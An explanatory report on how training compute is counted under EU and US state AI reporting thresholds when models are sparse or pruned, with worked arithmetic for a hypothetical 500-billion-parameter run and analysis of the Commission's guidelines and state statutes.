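# How training compute is counted for AI reporting thresholds when training is sparse or pruned early

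## What a compute threshold counts, and what sparsity changes

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI model. Several laws use it to determine which developers must notify a regulator, assess risks or take other precautions. The European Union's AI Act sets its threshold at 10^25 operations. In the United States, Executive Order 14110 set a threshold of 10^26 in 2023, but President Trump later revoked the order.

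Training compute is simple to count when every parameter in the model is used in every training step. In sparse training, the developer holds most of the parameters at zero for some or all of the run, and operations on those zeros contribute nothing to the result. The same training run may be well over the reporting threshold if these operations count, but under it, with no report owed, if they don't.

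### Why laws count operations

Training a model means repeatedly adjusting its parameters, the numbers inside it, using data. Training compute is the amount of computation this takes. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) argue for using it as a legal trigger, mainly on the grounds that it tracks capability. Researchers have found regularities, called scaling laws, in which more training compute goes with a lower loss, a measure of the model's prediction errors. A lower loss tends to go with better performance on real tasks, and better performance with more potential for harm. None of these links is tight, and Heim and Koessler themselves call compute "a very crude proxy for risk". They therefore propose using it only as an initial filter to pick out models for a closer look, with evaluations of each model then determining what precautions it needs. *Beyond Training*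 (2026), a paper on governing AI systems once they are in use, likewise accepts compute thresholds only as a pre-screen.

Compute is a crude measure, but it is available early. A developer about to occupy thousands of chips for months has already planned the run, so it can estimate the compute before there is a model to test or users to count. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, estimate that developers typically know one to three weeks before the main run begins that it will cross a threshold. Runs that use more compute also cost more. At Heim and Koessler's rough prices, a run of 10^25 operations cost about $7 million and one of 10^26 about $70 million, so thresholds at those levels keep universities and small firms out of scope.

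Outsiders can also check training compute, at least in principle. A cloud company can see how many chips a customer used and for how long, without access to the model's design or data. In practice this check hardly exists. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) surveyed the existing regimes and found that they all rely on figures developers report themselves, with no independent technical means of verifying them. Convenience probably explains more of the law than any of these arguments. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) says the metric is used mainly because it makes models of concern easy to identify, and *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) describes useful thresholds as compromises between what deserves scrutiny and what regulators can measure.

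Heim and Koessler also argue that compute is hard to game, because a developer who uses less of it with a given architecture and training algorithm gets a weaker model. That is plausible for the compute a developer uses, but much less obvious for the figure it declares. Under a rule that leaves out operations on zeros, the declared figure can drop by a factor of five with no change to the chips, the electricity bill or the finished model.

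### Six operations per parameter per token

A floating-point operation, or FLOP, is a single addition or multiplication. FLOP measures the total number of operations, and FLOP/s measures the number per second. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law-journal article, compares the total to the distance a car has travelled, which would make FLOP/s the car's speed. Heim and Koessler give the example of an Nvidia A100 chip that performs 312 trillion operations a second. In a week at that speed, it performs 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP.

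Language models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In the forward pass, each layer of the model in turn multiplies a token's numerical representation by a grid of parameters, and the model then outputs a prediction. The backward pass uses the prediction's error to calculate, layer by layer from last to first, how each parameter should change.

How much arithmetic is that? Take a toy layer with ten parameters in two rows of five, so that five numbers go in and two come out. The derivation in *TESSERA v2* (2026), a paper on models of Earth-observation data, has three steps:

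1. In the forward pass, each parameter multiplies one incoming number and the product goes into a running sum. That is one multiplication and one addition per parameter, 20 FLOP for the layer.
2. In the backward pass, the layer translates the error at its outputs into an error at its inputs, so that the layer before it can learn as well. Every parameter again takes part in one multiplication and one addition, another 20 FLOP.
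3. The layer also needs a correction for each of its own parameters: the error at that parameter's output times the number at its input, added to the corrections from other tokens. This costs 20 FLOP more.

The total is 60 FLOP for ten parameters, or six per parameter per token: two forward and four backward. For a whole model with N parameters and D training tokens,

C ≈ 6 × N × D.

The formula omits some operations, chiefly those in attention, the mechanism by which a model relates each token to the others in a passage. Attention involves multiplications between tokens that use no parameters, and the number of these per token grows with the length of the passage. *ForgeTrain* (2026), a paper on AI-written training software, counted each operation and put attention at 18.8% of the arithmetic for a model with half a billion parameters reading passages of 4,096 tokens. The gap is usually smaller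 for models large enough to matter for thresholds. For Llama 3.1 405B, a large open model from Meta, Erben and colleagues found a difference of about 6% between the formula (3.8 × 10^25 operations) and a detailed calculation (4.06 × 10^25).

Confusing units causes a larger error than attention does. Chip engineers often count a multiplication and the addition that follows it as one "multiply-accumulate", while FLOP counts treat them as two operations, so confusing the two puts the total off by a factor of two. *Spartan* (2022), a paper on training sparse networks, remarks that some earlier work used the two kinds of count interchangeably.

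An invented example will serve as the yardstick from here on. The reference run trains a language model of 500 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens. With every parameter in use it needs

6 × (5 × 10^11) × 10^13 = 3 × 10^25 FLOP,

three times the European threshold.

There is a second route to the same number, through the machines. The European Commission's *Training compute of general-purpose AI models* (2025), an annex to its guidelines on the AI Act, accepts either route and writes the second as

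C = chips × time × peak speed × utilisation.

Utilisation is the fraction of their theoretical peak speed that the chips achieve. The chips are idle much of the time, until data reaches them, and Erben and colleagues put the usual utilisation for language models at 20% to 60%. An Nvidia H100 has a peak of roughly 10^15 FLOP/s in the 16-bit format common in training, so ten thousand of them at 40% utilisation would finish the reference run in about 87 days.

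### Zeros that the chips still multiply

Pruning means removing parameters from a network, and developers do it before, during or after training. A common method drops the parameters closest to zero, on the theory that they matter least. The record of what stays and what goes is the mask, a grid of ones and zeros in the same shape as the parameters. Here is the toy layer again, with a mask that keeps the two largest of its ten parameters:

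```
parameters                  mask             after masking

3   -1   0.5   2    -4      0  0  0  0  1    0  0  0  0  -4
1    6  -2     0.3  -0.7    0  1  0  0  0    0  6  0  0   0
```

Two of the ten parameters survive, so the density is 20% and the sparsity 80%. Given the inputs 1, 2, 3, 1, 2, the layer returns −8 and 12. Someone working by hand would use only the two surviving parameters and need four operations (two multiplications and two additions to a running sum). A graphics chip running its ordinary matrix routine performs all 20 operations, because that routine processes the full grid and cannot skip zeros. In the backward pass, the chip likewise computes a correction for every parameter, including the eight that the mask will hold at zero.

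Badour, van Keulen and Mocanu (2026) report in *Beyond Masked Sparsity* that most implementations of sparse training apply a mask to a full grid of parameters and still run the dense multiplication. They timed the multiplication of a 5,000 × 5,000 grid at 95% sparsity by a single input on a consumer graphics card. The masked version took 50.5 milliseconds, about twice as long as the 25.4 milliseconds for the dense version, because the chip did the full multiplication and also had to apply the mask.

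The same layer can also run with truly sparse computation. Badour and colleagues wrote a routine that stores only the surviving parameters, each with its row and column number. It ran the layer in 7.3 milliseconds, 3.5 times faster than dense, with a twentieth of the arithmetic, so even real sparsity reduces time far less than it reduces operations. The result is also narrow. When they repeated the test on an A100 with four inputs at once, other sparse routines were faster than theirs on the larger grids, and the biggest language model they trained end to end was GPT-2, which is tiny by the standards of any threshold.

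Some sparse models skip only part of the arithmetic that their design would let them skip. *Continual LLM Upcycling* (2026) describes a recipe for turning a dense language model into a sparse one. In the sparse model, each feed-forward layer (the part of the network that processes tokens one at a time) uses only a quarter of its internal channels for any given token. On GPUs, however, the first two of the layer's three parameter matrices still run in full before a mask removes the unused channels, and only the third takes less computation. If the three matrices are equally large, the GPUs perform about 75% of the dense layer's forward-pass arithmetic, while the design calls for 25%. The paper describes its GPU runs as a simulation of what dedicated hardware could do.

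Research papers on sparsity tend to publish a theoretical operation count. *[Reproducibility Report] Rigging the Lottery* (2021), a replication of a well-known sparse training method, counts "theoretical FLOPs" as though the hardware could skip any zero anywhere. *One Loop, Two Gains* (2026) prunes with a standard PyTorch tool that masks weights without removing them, then multiplies each layer's dense count by its density to get the sparse count. *Sparse Training of Neural Networks based on Multilevel Mirror Descent* (2026) uses a similar convention to arrive at 6% of the compute of dense training for one image classifier. These figures are a legitimate way to compare algorithms independently of the chips they run on. But the researchers mostly did not use hardware that could skip zeros this way, and a developer who followed the convention in a regulatory filing would be reporting the operations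 that such hardware would perform.

### The counts, and one ambiguous word

Suppose the developer of the reference run masks 80% of the parameters throughout training, leaving 100 billion active, and still trains on 10 trillion tokens. The run's training compute could then arguably be any of three totals.

The executed count includes every operation the chips carried out, even multiplications by zero. The active-parameter count includes only operations that involve active, non-zero parameters, even if the chips carried out others. For this run, it is 6 × 100 billion × 10 trillion, or 6 × 10^24 FLOP. The dense-equivalent count is the number of operations the same run would have needed if it had used every parameter of the unpruned network throughout.

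| Count | Masked, ordinary dense routines | Routines that skip every zero |
|---|---|---|
| Executed | 3 × 10^25 | about 6 × 10^24 |
| Active-parameter | 6 × 10^24 | 6 × 10^24 |
| Dense-equivalent | 3 × 10^25 | 3 × 10^25 |

The European threshold of 10^25 falls between the two values in this table. Only the executed count depends on the software, so it suits a rule meant to measure work done better than one meant to treat identical models alike.

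Whether the hardware formula yields the executed count depends on how the utilisation figure was calculated. Engineers often multiply the tokens processed per second by the operations per token, then divide by the peak speed of the chips. The operations per token depend on which parameters they choose to count. Counting all 500 billion parameters gives 40% utilisation for the ten thousand H100s, while counting only the active fifth gives 8% for the same work over the same 87 days. With 8% utilisation, the formula gives 6 × 10^24 operations.

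The whole-pipeline count includes the final run and every earlier run whose weights or mask the final model uses. If the developer first trained the full dense model to find out which fifth of the parameters to keep, that search alone used 3 × 10^25 FLOP. The search and final run together total 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP when counting only active parameters, or 6 × 10^25 when counting all operations executed with ordinary masking. Whole-pipeline counting determines only which runs to include, so a rule that uses it must also specify which operations to count.

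The last quantity, loss-matched dense compute, is the compute that a dense model would need to reach the same prediction error as the sparse one. Finding it takes experiments, because it can't be obtained by counting alone. *Towards Structured Dynamic Sparse Pre-Training of BERT* (2021) uses a similar method, which is to train dense models of different sizes, interpolate between them to find the point where task performance equals that of the sparse model, and read off the dense compute at that point.

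Unfortunately people use "dense-equivalent" for both ideas, for the operations of the unpruned network and for the dense model that performs equally well. The two can be far apart. Wu, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *When Data Is Scarce*, define dense-equivalent model size purely by arithmetic, as the number of non-zero parameters divided by one minus the sparsity. For the masked reference run that gives 100 billion ÷ 0.2, the original 500 billion. They also claim that sparse models at the best sparsity match dense accuracy with roughly eight to ten times fewer training FLOP. Applied to the reference run's 6 × 10^24 active operations, that ratio would put loss-matched dense compute somewhere between 4.8 × 10^25 and 6 × 10^25, well *above* the dense-equivalent count of 3 × 10^25. I wouldn't lean on the extrapolation, since

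 the largest model in their tests had 7.68 billion dense-equivalent parameters, about a sixty-fifth of the reference run's size, and their setting was one in which data is short and models reread it. The gap can also open the other way. If the masked model turned out no better than a dense model of 100 billion parameters trained on the same tokens, its loss-matched dense compute would be just 6 × 10^24. From here on, "dense-equivalent" refers to operations only, and matched performance always goes by the name loss-matched dense compute.

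No law or official guidance appears to define "dense-equivalent compute" in either sense. The European Commission's annex doesn't use the term and contains no rule on sparsity. For "some dense large language models", it gives a formula of six operations per parameter per token, using the total number of parameters. For other designs, it gives a general instruction to multiply the number of passes by the operations in each. Erben and colleagues recommend counting only the operations that involve active parameters in sparse models, but their study doesn't bind the Commission. A developer who wrote "dense-equivalent compute: 3 × 10^25 FLOP" in a notification today would have to explain the term.

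## The European Union's threshold and the Commission's counting rules

That notification would go to the European Commission, which enforces the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. The Act has very little on counting, so most of the detail is in guidelines the Commission published in 2025. The guidelines explain how the Commission interprets the Act when enforcing it, but they don't bind developers, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation.

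### The presumption above 10^25

Article 51 of the EU's AI Act classifies a general-purpose model as one "with systemic risk" if it has high-impact capabilities, meaning those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. The law presumes that a model has them once "the cumulative amount of computation used for its training" passes 10^25 floating-point operations. If a model is classified this way, its provider, usually the company that developed it, must evaluate it, assess and reduce its systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect it against cyberattack.

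*Recital 111*, one of the explanatory paragraphs that precede the articles, clarifies what "cumulative" means. The total includes computation across all activities "intended to enhance the capabilities of the model prior to deployment". The recital's examples are pre-training (the main run on a large body of data), synthetic data generation, and fine-tuning (later training for narrower purposes).

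Under the European Commission's *Article 52*, the provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model meeting the condition, or of learning that it will. This two-week period can start before training does. Developers allocate chips well in advance, so the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) call for an estimate before the large pre-training run begins. If the estimate is above the threshold, the provider sends it to the Commission, to two significant digits, and explains how it was calculated. A provider whose estimate is below the threshold has to keep tracking compute for the rest of the model's life.

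The developer of a sparse model would disclose in that description whether it had counted operations on zeros, but only developers above the threshold have to send one. The masked reference run comes to 3 × 10^25 FLOP with those operations and 6 × 10^24 without them, so a developer who leaves them out falls below the threshold and files nothing. Unless the Commission uses its powers to demand information, it may never learn that the developer could have counted them.

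A provider above the threshold can argue that its model, exceptionally, presents no systemic risk, mainly by showing with actual or forecast benchmark results that the model isn't among the most advanced at the time. The burden of proof is on the provider, and the Commission won't accept safety measures as a reason to reclassify the model. The developer of the masked reference run could declare 3 × 10^25 and argue that a model with 100 billion working parameters is much less advanced than the leading models. It would still have to meet all the obligations while the Commission considered the argument. The Commission also looks at how far the compute exceeds the threshold, so the counting rule also affects this decision.

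The Commission can still designate a model with a low count as having systemic risk on other grounds, including its number of users, its autonomy and the tools it can use. The count then determines when the obligations began. If a provider crossed the threshold and failed to notify the Commission, they apply from the moment of crossing, and the Commission may impose a fine. If the model was under the threshold, they apply only once the provider learns of the designation. For an unreported masked run, whether the provider was already in breach could therefore depend on whether the zeros count.

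### The lower criterion for general-purpose models

The Commission uses a much lower figure, 10^23 FLOP, to help decide whether a model is general-purpose. The Act defines such models by their generality and their competence at a wide range of tasks, but gives no compute figure. The Commission therefore added an indicative criterion, which a model meets if its training compute exceeds 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language, or generate images or video from text. The Commission regards that much compute as typical for a model of one billion parameters trained on a large amount of data.

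The Commission first proposed a lower figure, 10^22, as the law firm Orrick noted in *EU Commission* (2025), a comparison of the draft with the final text. The Commission explained in a footnote that several of the models behind the first proposal came from academic groups and research non-profits, and that it had decided these were unrepresentative of the models the Act should cover.

Sparsity can also move a model below this threshold. Training a dense model with 10 billion parameters on 5 trillion tokens takes 3 × 10^23 FLOP. If 80% of the parameters are masked and operations on the zeros aren't counted, the figure falls to 6 × 10^22. The result matters less here, though, because the criterion is only indicative. A model below the threshold is still general-purpose if it can competently do a wide range of tasks, and exceeding the threshold doesn't make a model general-purpose if it can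 only transcribe speech.

### What goes into the total

The counting rules are in the annex to the guidelines. The official copy, C(2025) 5045, can be downloaded in all 24 EU languages from the European Commission's page *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025). Citing the annex section as well as the paragraph is safer, because some of the internal references are three paragraphs off. For example, paragraph 15 refers to paragraph 115 for the meaning of "training compute", but the definition is in paragraph 118.

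The Commission's download page gives 18 July 2025 as the guidelines' publication date and lists no later version. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026), a law firm's update, dates them to 28 April 2026 in one passage and 18 July 2026 in another. The second date is probably a slip for 18 July 2025. The first may refer to formal adoption, since artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* (2025) described the July 2025 text as a draft that the Commission would formally adopt after translation. Mayer Brown describes the same 10^23 criterion and mentions no change to the annex, so there is no good reason to think that the counting rules changed.

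Paragraph 118 gives "training compute" a narrow and a broad meaning. Developers use the narrow meaning, compute "directly contributing to parameter updates", for the 10^23 criterion. They use the broad meaning, the cumulative total from Recital 111, to determine whether a model has passed 10^25.

For the cumulative total, the Commission decided against a complete list of what to include, because training methods change too quickly. As a general rule, providers should count "all compute that contributed or will contribute to the model's capabilities". Paragraphs 119 to 122 then work through examples:

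| Compute spent on | Included? |
|---|---|
| Training steps that update the parameters | Yes |
| Generating private synthetic data, including samples the developer discards | Yes |
| Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible | Not required |
| Training existing weights that the developer merges into the model or starts from | Yes |
| Training a parent model whose outputs the new model learns to imitate (distillation) | Not required |
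| Training auxiliary models, such as the reward models that score a model's answers | Not required |
| Evaluations and red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave) | Not required |
| Research that helps only through lessons learnt by humans | Not required |
| Recomputing intermediate results to save memory | Not required |

The rule on synthetic data is stricter than it may look. If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, it counts the compute for all 100, because it needed all of them to find those 10. Suppose that the developer of the reference run has a 500-billion-parameter model write a trillion tokens and keeps a tenth of them. Generating text takes only forward passes, at two operations per parameter per token, so this adds

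2 × (5 × 10^11) × 10^12 = 10^24 FLOP.

These extras equal about 3% of the dense total for the reference run but 17% of the active-parameter count for the masked version, so they matter more when the main run's figure is smaller.

The last row of the table is the most relevant to zeros. The backward pass needs intermediate results from the forward pass, and storing them all takes a lot of memory, so developers often discard some and recalculate them when needed. If a developer repeated the entire forward pass this way, training would take eight operations per parameter per token instead of six, and the chips would perform 4 × 10^25 operations in the dense reference run. The developer may still report 3 × 10^25. So the Commission doesn't require developers to count every operation the chips perform, at least when the extra ones only repeat earlier work.

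Distillation is harder to reconcile with the general rule. A model that learns from a parent's outputs may owe much of its ability to the parent's training, and the Commission gives no reason for leaving that training out. The forward passes in which a parent generates private training data do count, so a developer may count the compute used to run the parent but not the compute used to train it.

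### Estimating the total

Providers may use any estimation method, as long as the result is, in their best judgement, accurate to within 30% of the figure they report. A reported figure of 3.0 × 10^25 therefore allows for a true total between 2.1 × 10^25 and 3.9 × 10^25. A provider that estimates 7.7 × 10^24 in good faith does not have to notify the Commission, even though the true total could be just over the 10^25 threshold. It would have to notify if its tracking later showed that the run had exceeded the threshold.

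The 30% margin is too small to cover the difference that counting masked parameters can make. If a developer leaves them out and the Commission thinks they count, the correct figure will be within 30% of the declared one only if the developer masks less than about 23% of the model. At 80% sparsity, the correct figure would be five times the declared one. The Commission also introduced the margin to allow for imprecise estimates, such as those made before training ends, and that reason doesn't apply to a developer who knows exactly how many zeros its chips multiplied.

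All operations count equally, whatever their numerical precision. Many chips can process 8-bit numbers roughly twice as fast as 16-bit ones, with some loss of accuracy. Switching to 8-bit numbers can shorten a training run and cut the electricity bill, but it doesn't change the number of operations or the declared figure.

The annex allows a hardware-based or an architecture-based approach to estimating compute. In its worked examples of the hardware formula, the Commission assumes a utilisation rate rather than measuring it. For an image model whose developer disclosed 200,000 hours on A100 chips, it took a peak of 300 trillion operations per second, assumed 50% utilisation and calculated about 10^23 FLOP. At the same utilisation, the estimate for the reference run would be 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP whether or not the developer had masked any parameters, because the formula does not depend on them.

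The architecture-based approach includes a shortcut for "some dense large language models", which estimates training compute as 6 × parameters × tokens. Tokens count again each time the model is trained on them. In one of its examples, the Commission counts 164 passes over the same 61 billion tokens as about 10 trillion tokens.

A footnote says a dense model is "large" enough for the shortcut if its parameter count is well above one twelfth of the number of tokens in its input. The Commission wanted to ensure that attention, which the formula omits, is negligible, but the test can't do that. For passages of 4,096 tokens, one twelfth is 341, and every language model has more parameters than that. *ForgeTrain*'s half-billion-parameter model passes easily, yet attention made up 18.8% of its arithmetic. The drafters may have meant the model's width (how many numbers represent each token) instead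 of its parameter count. The omission usually matters little for frontier models, but the slip gives no reason to think the Commission tested these formulas on unusual designs.

### Whether a masked zero counts

The shortcut is for dense models, so a developer of a sparse model has to use the general method and estimate "the number of operations performed based on the relevant model's architecture". To do this, the developer needs to know whether a chip performs one of these operations when it multiplies an input by a masked zero.

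On a literal reading, multiplying by a masked weight counts as a floating-point operation. Article 3(67) of the Act defines such an operation as any mathematical operation or assignment involving floating-point numbers, and zero is a floating-point number. The word "performed" also suggests counting what the machine did. The hardware-based approach, which starts from the chips, gives the same result with an ordinary utilisation figure. The masked reference run would then come to 3 × 10^25 floating-point operations, unless the developer used software that actually skipped the zeros.

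A developer whose software can't skip masked zeros could still argue for the lower figure by citing the words "based on the relevant model's architecture". If the architecture is the sparse network, it requires only 6 × 10^24 operations, and the rest are a side effect of the software. The general rule gives this reading some support, since multiplying by a masked zero contributes nothing to the model's capabilities. The exclusion for recomputed results also supports it, because there the Commission already lets developers leave out operations that the chips performed.

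The narrower definition doesn't govern the 10^25 threshold, and it probably doesn't exclude the arithmetic spent on masked parameters. In the backward pass, a chip computes a correction for every masked parameter and the mask then cancels it, so this arithmetic doesn't update any parameter. A developer could argue that the definition therefore leaves it out, but the Commission probably chose the wording to separate training steps from other activities, such as generating data, rather than to distinguish between operations within a step.

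The literal reading is stronger, because the exclusion for recomputation is specific and the Commission could easily have exempted all useless arithmetic if it had wanted to. But the Commission describes its list of exclusions as examples and expects the list to change. The Joint Research Centre study, which the Commission ordered, also recommends counting only active parameters. A developer could therefore argue for declaring 6 × 10^24, but it would be taking a legal risk.

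It is unclear whether the instruction to count all operations equally includes multiplications by zero. Read alone, it seems to, but the sentence adds "independently of floating-point precision", so the instruction may deal only with number formats.

### A dense run before the sparse one

If the developer of the reference run finds its mask by training the dense model first, the annex has rules that apply to that search, but they support different conclusions.

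Under paragraph 121, if a model starts from existing weights, the compute used to train them counts toward its total. The total for a sparse model that starts from the trained values of its surviving parameters would therefore include the compute from the dense run. However, paragraph 122 exempts compute that improves a model only through lessons learnt by humans, such as exploratory research that leads to more efficient training. A developer could describe the dense run as exploratory research into which parts of the network matter.

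The rules are hard to apply when a developer keeps the mask but none of the trained values. Paragraph 121 doesn't clearly apply, because no trained weights pass to the new model. The exemption also fits poorly, because the mask passes directly from one run to the next without anyone needing to learn from it. That leaves the general rule, which favours counting the dense run if its mask improved the final model. The treatment of synthetic data is similar, since a developer must count the samples it discarded while selecting the good ones, but the Commission has not extended that reasoning to parameters.

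Under the Commission's guidelines, a model's lifecycle begins with its large pre-training run, and whatever the same provider does to it afterwards belongs to the same model. (If a different company modifies it, a separate test based on a third of the original compute applies.) Smaller experimental runs may come before the large one. If the dense run is the large pre-training run, then the sparse network is a later stage of a model that had already passed 10^25. If the dense run is an experiment, it used an unusual amount of compute for one, with five times as many active parameters as the run it was meant to prepare for. Which description fits will depend on what carries over from the dense run to the sparse one, and this varies between pruning methods.

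### Enforcement and the pressure to raise the threshold

The obligations have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission had no power to enforce them for the first year. According to the European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*, it can impose fines from 2 August 2026, and models on the market before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission's pages on Articles 51 and 52 mention no dispute over a compute estimate, though it wouldn't announce one there. The Commission has had its enforcement powers for only two months, so a published decision on masked parameters would be surprising.

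The threshold itself may change first. The European Commission lists it among the parts of the Act that it can amend without the full legislative procedure. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported in April that experts and EU governments had urged an update but that the Commission had not committed to one. He described the threshold as a product of 2023 and expected tens of models to exceed it within months. The figure is still 10^25 in the consolidated text of 27 July 2026, which includes that summer's amendments.

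The case for raising the threshold rests on the Act's definition of high-impact capabilities, which compares a model with the most advanced ones. The Commission accepts that this standard changes over time. As the largest training runs grow, a fixed threshold covers more and more models that are no longer near the frontier. But Recital 111 also gives algorithmic improvements as a reason to adjust the threshold, and these can justify lowering it. If better methods produce the same capabilities with less compute, a threshold meant to catch those capabilities should be lowered. Effective sparse training would be an improvement of this kind.

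Neither change would settle how to count. At 80% sparsity, the counting rule determines the outcome for any run whose dense total is between one and five times the threshold. That range is now 10^25 to 5 × 10^25, which includes the reference run. A threshold of 10^26 would move the range to 10^26 to 5 × 10^26. The reference run would then be exempt under either count, but the same dispute would arise over larger models.

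## The thresholds in United States law

American thresholds have stood at 10^26 operations from the start, so the reference run falls below all of them. Even if its developer counts every multiplication by zero and a full dense search for the mask, the total is 6 × 10^25. Larger versions of the same run do reach the threshold, and their developers get much less guidance on counting than the European Commission provides. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*, a law firm's briefing, puts only a handful of models above 10^26 today but cites projections of about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030.

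### Executive Order 14110 and the Commerce proposal

President Biden's Executive Order 14110, issued in October 2023, required the Department of Commerce to collect reports from companies developing powerful general-purpose models. It set the threshold at 10^26 "integer or floating-point operations", or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data.

In September 2024 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed a reporting rule in the Federal Register (2024). The rule would have required companies to report each quarter any "AI model training run using more than 10^26 computational operations" that they had carried out or planned for the next six months. The bureau estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded its thresholds for models and computing clusters.

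The proposal counted a multiplication and the addition that follows it as two operations, a rule that the state laws lack. This rules out the factor-of-two error of counting them as one. The proposal made no exception for multiplying by zero, so on an ordinary chip routine the toy layer's forward pass would count as 20 operations per token with or without its mask.

The proposal mentions sparsity only in the threshold for computing clusters. A cluster was reportable if its theoretical peak exceeded 10^20 operations per second "for AI training, without sparsity". This wording excludes the higher speeds advertised for some chips when the data has suitable patterns of zeros. The drafters knew that sparsity could change a chip's rated speed, but they wrote nothing about how it affects the total operations counted for a training run.

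The bureau's proposal also applied the threshold to a single run. Suppose a developer spends 6 × 10^25 operations on a dense search for a mask and another 6 × 10^25 on the sparse run that uses it. Neither run is reportable alone, although together they exceed 10^26. The bureau could have argued that the two runs were one process, because it defined training broadly as "any process by which an AI model learns from data using computing power". The question is now moot because President Trump revoked the order that the proposal was meant to carry out.

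### One definition in three states

California, New York and Illinois have since passed laws that share almost the same definition. California's SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), puts the line for a "frontier model" at 10^26 operations, whether integer or floating-point. Any foundation model "trained using" more than that qualifies. A foundation model is trained on broad data and can be adapted to many tasks. The total "shall include" the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or "other material modifications" that the developer applies to a preceding foundation model. In reinforcement learning, a model learns from scores given to its outputs.

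New York reached this definition in two steps. The original RAISE Act, which the governor signed in December 2025, covered models that had used more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million in compute, as well as models distilled from them. The governor signed an amendment on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, a law firm's alert. The amendment dropped the cost test and the distillation clause (Cooley, *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover*, 2026) and uses California's wording on compute (New York State Senate, 2026).

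Illinois followed with SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. The engrossed text, which predates the governor's signature, has the same compute definition. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* describes the enacted law in matching terms. California's law is already in force, and New York's and Illinois's take effect on 1 January 2027.

None of the three definitions mentions sparsity, pruning or masks. They give no method for estimating compute and no margin of error. They also do not address generating synthetic data, which the European rules count, or distillation.

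The states don't explicitly require developers to disclose the count, either. Before releasing a frontier model, a developer in California must publish the model's release date, languages, intended uses and a few other details, but not its training compute. New York and Illinois require the same details. Unlike a European provider above the threshold, an American developer works out privately whether the law applies. If it wrongly concludes that its model is exempt, the only outward sign is that it hasn't published a required document.

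### The wording applied to larger runs

The reference run would come close to 10^26 if it kept its 500 billion parameters and 80% mask but trained on more tokens. The table assumes ordinary dense routines, and its last two columns also assume a full dense search on the same number of tokens.

| Tokens | Sparse run, executed | Sparse run, active-parameter | With search, executed | With search, active-parameter |
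|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 trillion | 3 × 10^25 | 6 × 10^24 | 6 × 10^25 | 3.6 × 10^25 |
| 20 trillion | 6 × 10^25 | 1.2 × 10^25 | 1.2 × 10^26 | 7.2 × 10^25 |
| 50 trillion | 1.5 × 10^26 | 3 × 10^25 | 3 × 10^26 | 1.8 × 10^26 |

At 50 trillion tokens, the sparse run alone exceeds the threshold only if operations on zeros are counted. "Trained using" more than 10^26 operations most naturally describes the operations the chips performed, which favours the executed count. A developer could argue that the operations on zeros took place during training but were not used to train the model. That argument has more support in Europe, where the Commission exempts some repeated arithmetic and refers to "the relevant model's architecture". The state definitions contain nothing comparable.

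A completely literal reading is also problematic because it would include the integer arithmetic chips do to locate numbers in memory, which the usual estimates of training compute leave out. Legislators probably included integer operations to stop developers from escaping the law by training in an integer number format. But if some integer operations don't count, applying the statute requires a counting convention it doesn't supply, and a developer could propose the one sparsity researchers use, which doesn't count operations on zeros. The executed count is still the safer reading, though not a certain one.

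The search for a mask matters most in the 20-trillion-token case. Each run takes 6 × 10^25 executed operations, so the developer is covered only if it has to add the runs together. It probably has to if the sparse run starts from the trained values of the surviving parameters. Pruning a dense foundation model and training it further looks like a material modification of a preceding model, so the original training run would also count.

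If the developer keeps only the mask and starts again from fresh values, the search is easier to leave out of the count. The sparse model's "original training run" would then be the sparse run, and the additions that the laws list all come after it. A regulator could still argue that "shall include" introduces a minimum rather than a complete list, and that the developer used the search to train the final model. But the regulator would have no general rule like the Commission's, under which compute counts if it contributed to the model's capabilities.

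New York's original distillation clause might have covered some of these models. A&O Shearman's *New York Enacts Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* describes distillation as using a larger model, or its output, "to train a smaller model with similar capabilities". Extracting a mask from a trained dense network and using it to train a sparse one arguably fits that description. The clause applied only if the larger model was a frontier model, so it would not have covered a model found by a search that used 6 × 10^25 operations.

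The state laws also treat anyone who has trained a frontier model as a frontier developer, whether or not they release it. In the 50-trillion-token case, the dense search uses 1.5 × 10^26 operations, which is above the 10^26 threshold, and produces a general-purpose model. Its developer is therefore a frontier developer even if it deletes that model and keeps only the mask. Whether it must publish a transparency report for the sparse model it then releases still depends on that model's own compute count.

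Counting the search also makes the dispute about zeros less important. At 80% sparsity with a full dense search, the combined total is twice the dense figure if zeros count and 1.2 times if they don't. These two totals fall on opposite sides of 10^26 only when the dense figure is between 5 × 10^25 and about 8.3 × 10^25. If the search isn't counted, that range is 10^26 to 5 × 10^26.

### What a revenue or cost test does to the incentive

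All three states reserve their heaviest duties for a "large frontier developer", which together with its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. It must publish a detailed plan for managing catastrophic risks and regularly send the state a summary of its assessments of the risks from using its models internally. In Illinois it must also pay for an annual audit. A smaller company above the compute threshold has lighter duties, mainly publishing basic facts about each model and reporting serious safety incidents.

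A company with revenue of $100 million therefore gains little from a low compute count. In New York and Illinois, the main civil penalties, up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, apply only to large frontier developers. A company with revenue of $10 billion and no model above 10^26 gains much more, because a low count on its first large training run keeps it out of the whole regime. Once one of its models exceeds 10^26, the company is a large frontier developer, and a low count on the next model avoids only the duties attached to that model.

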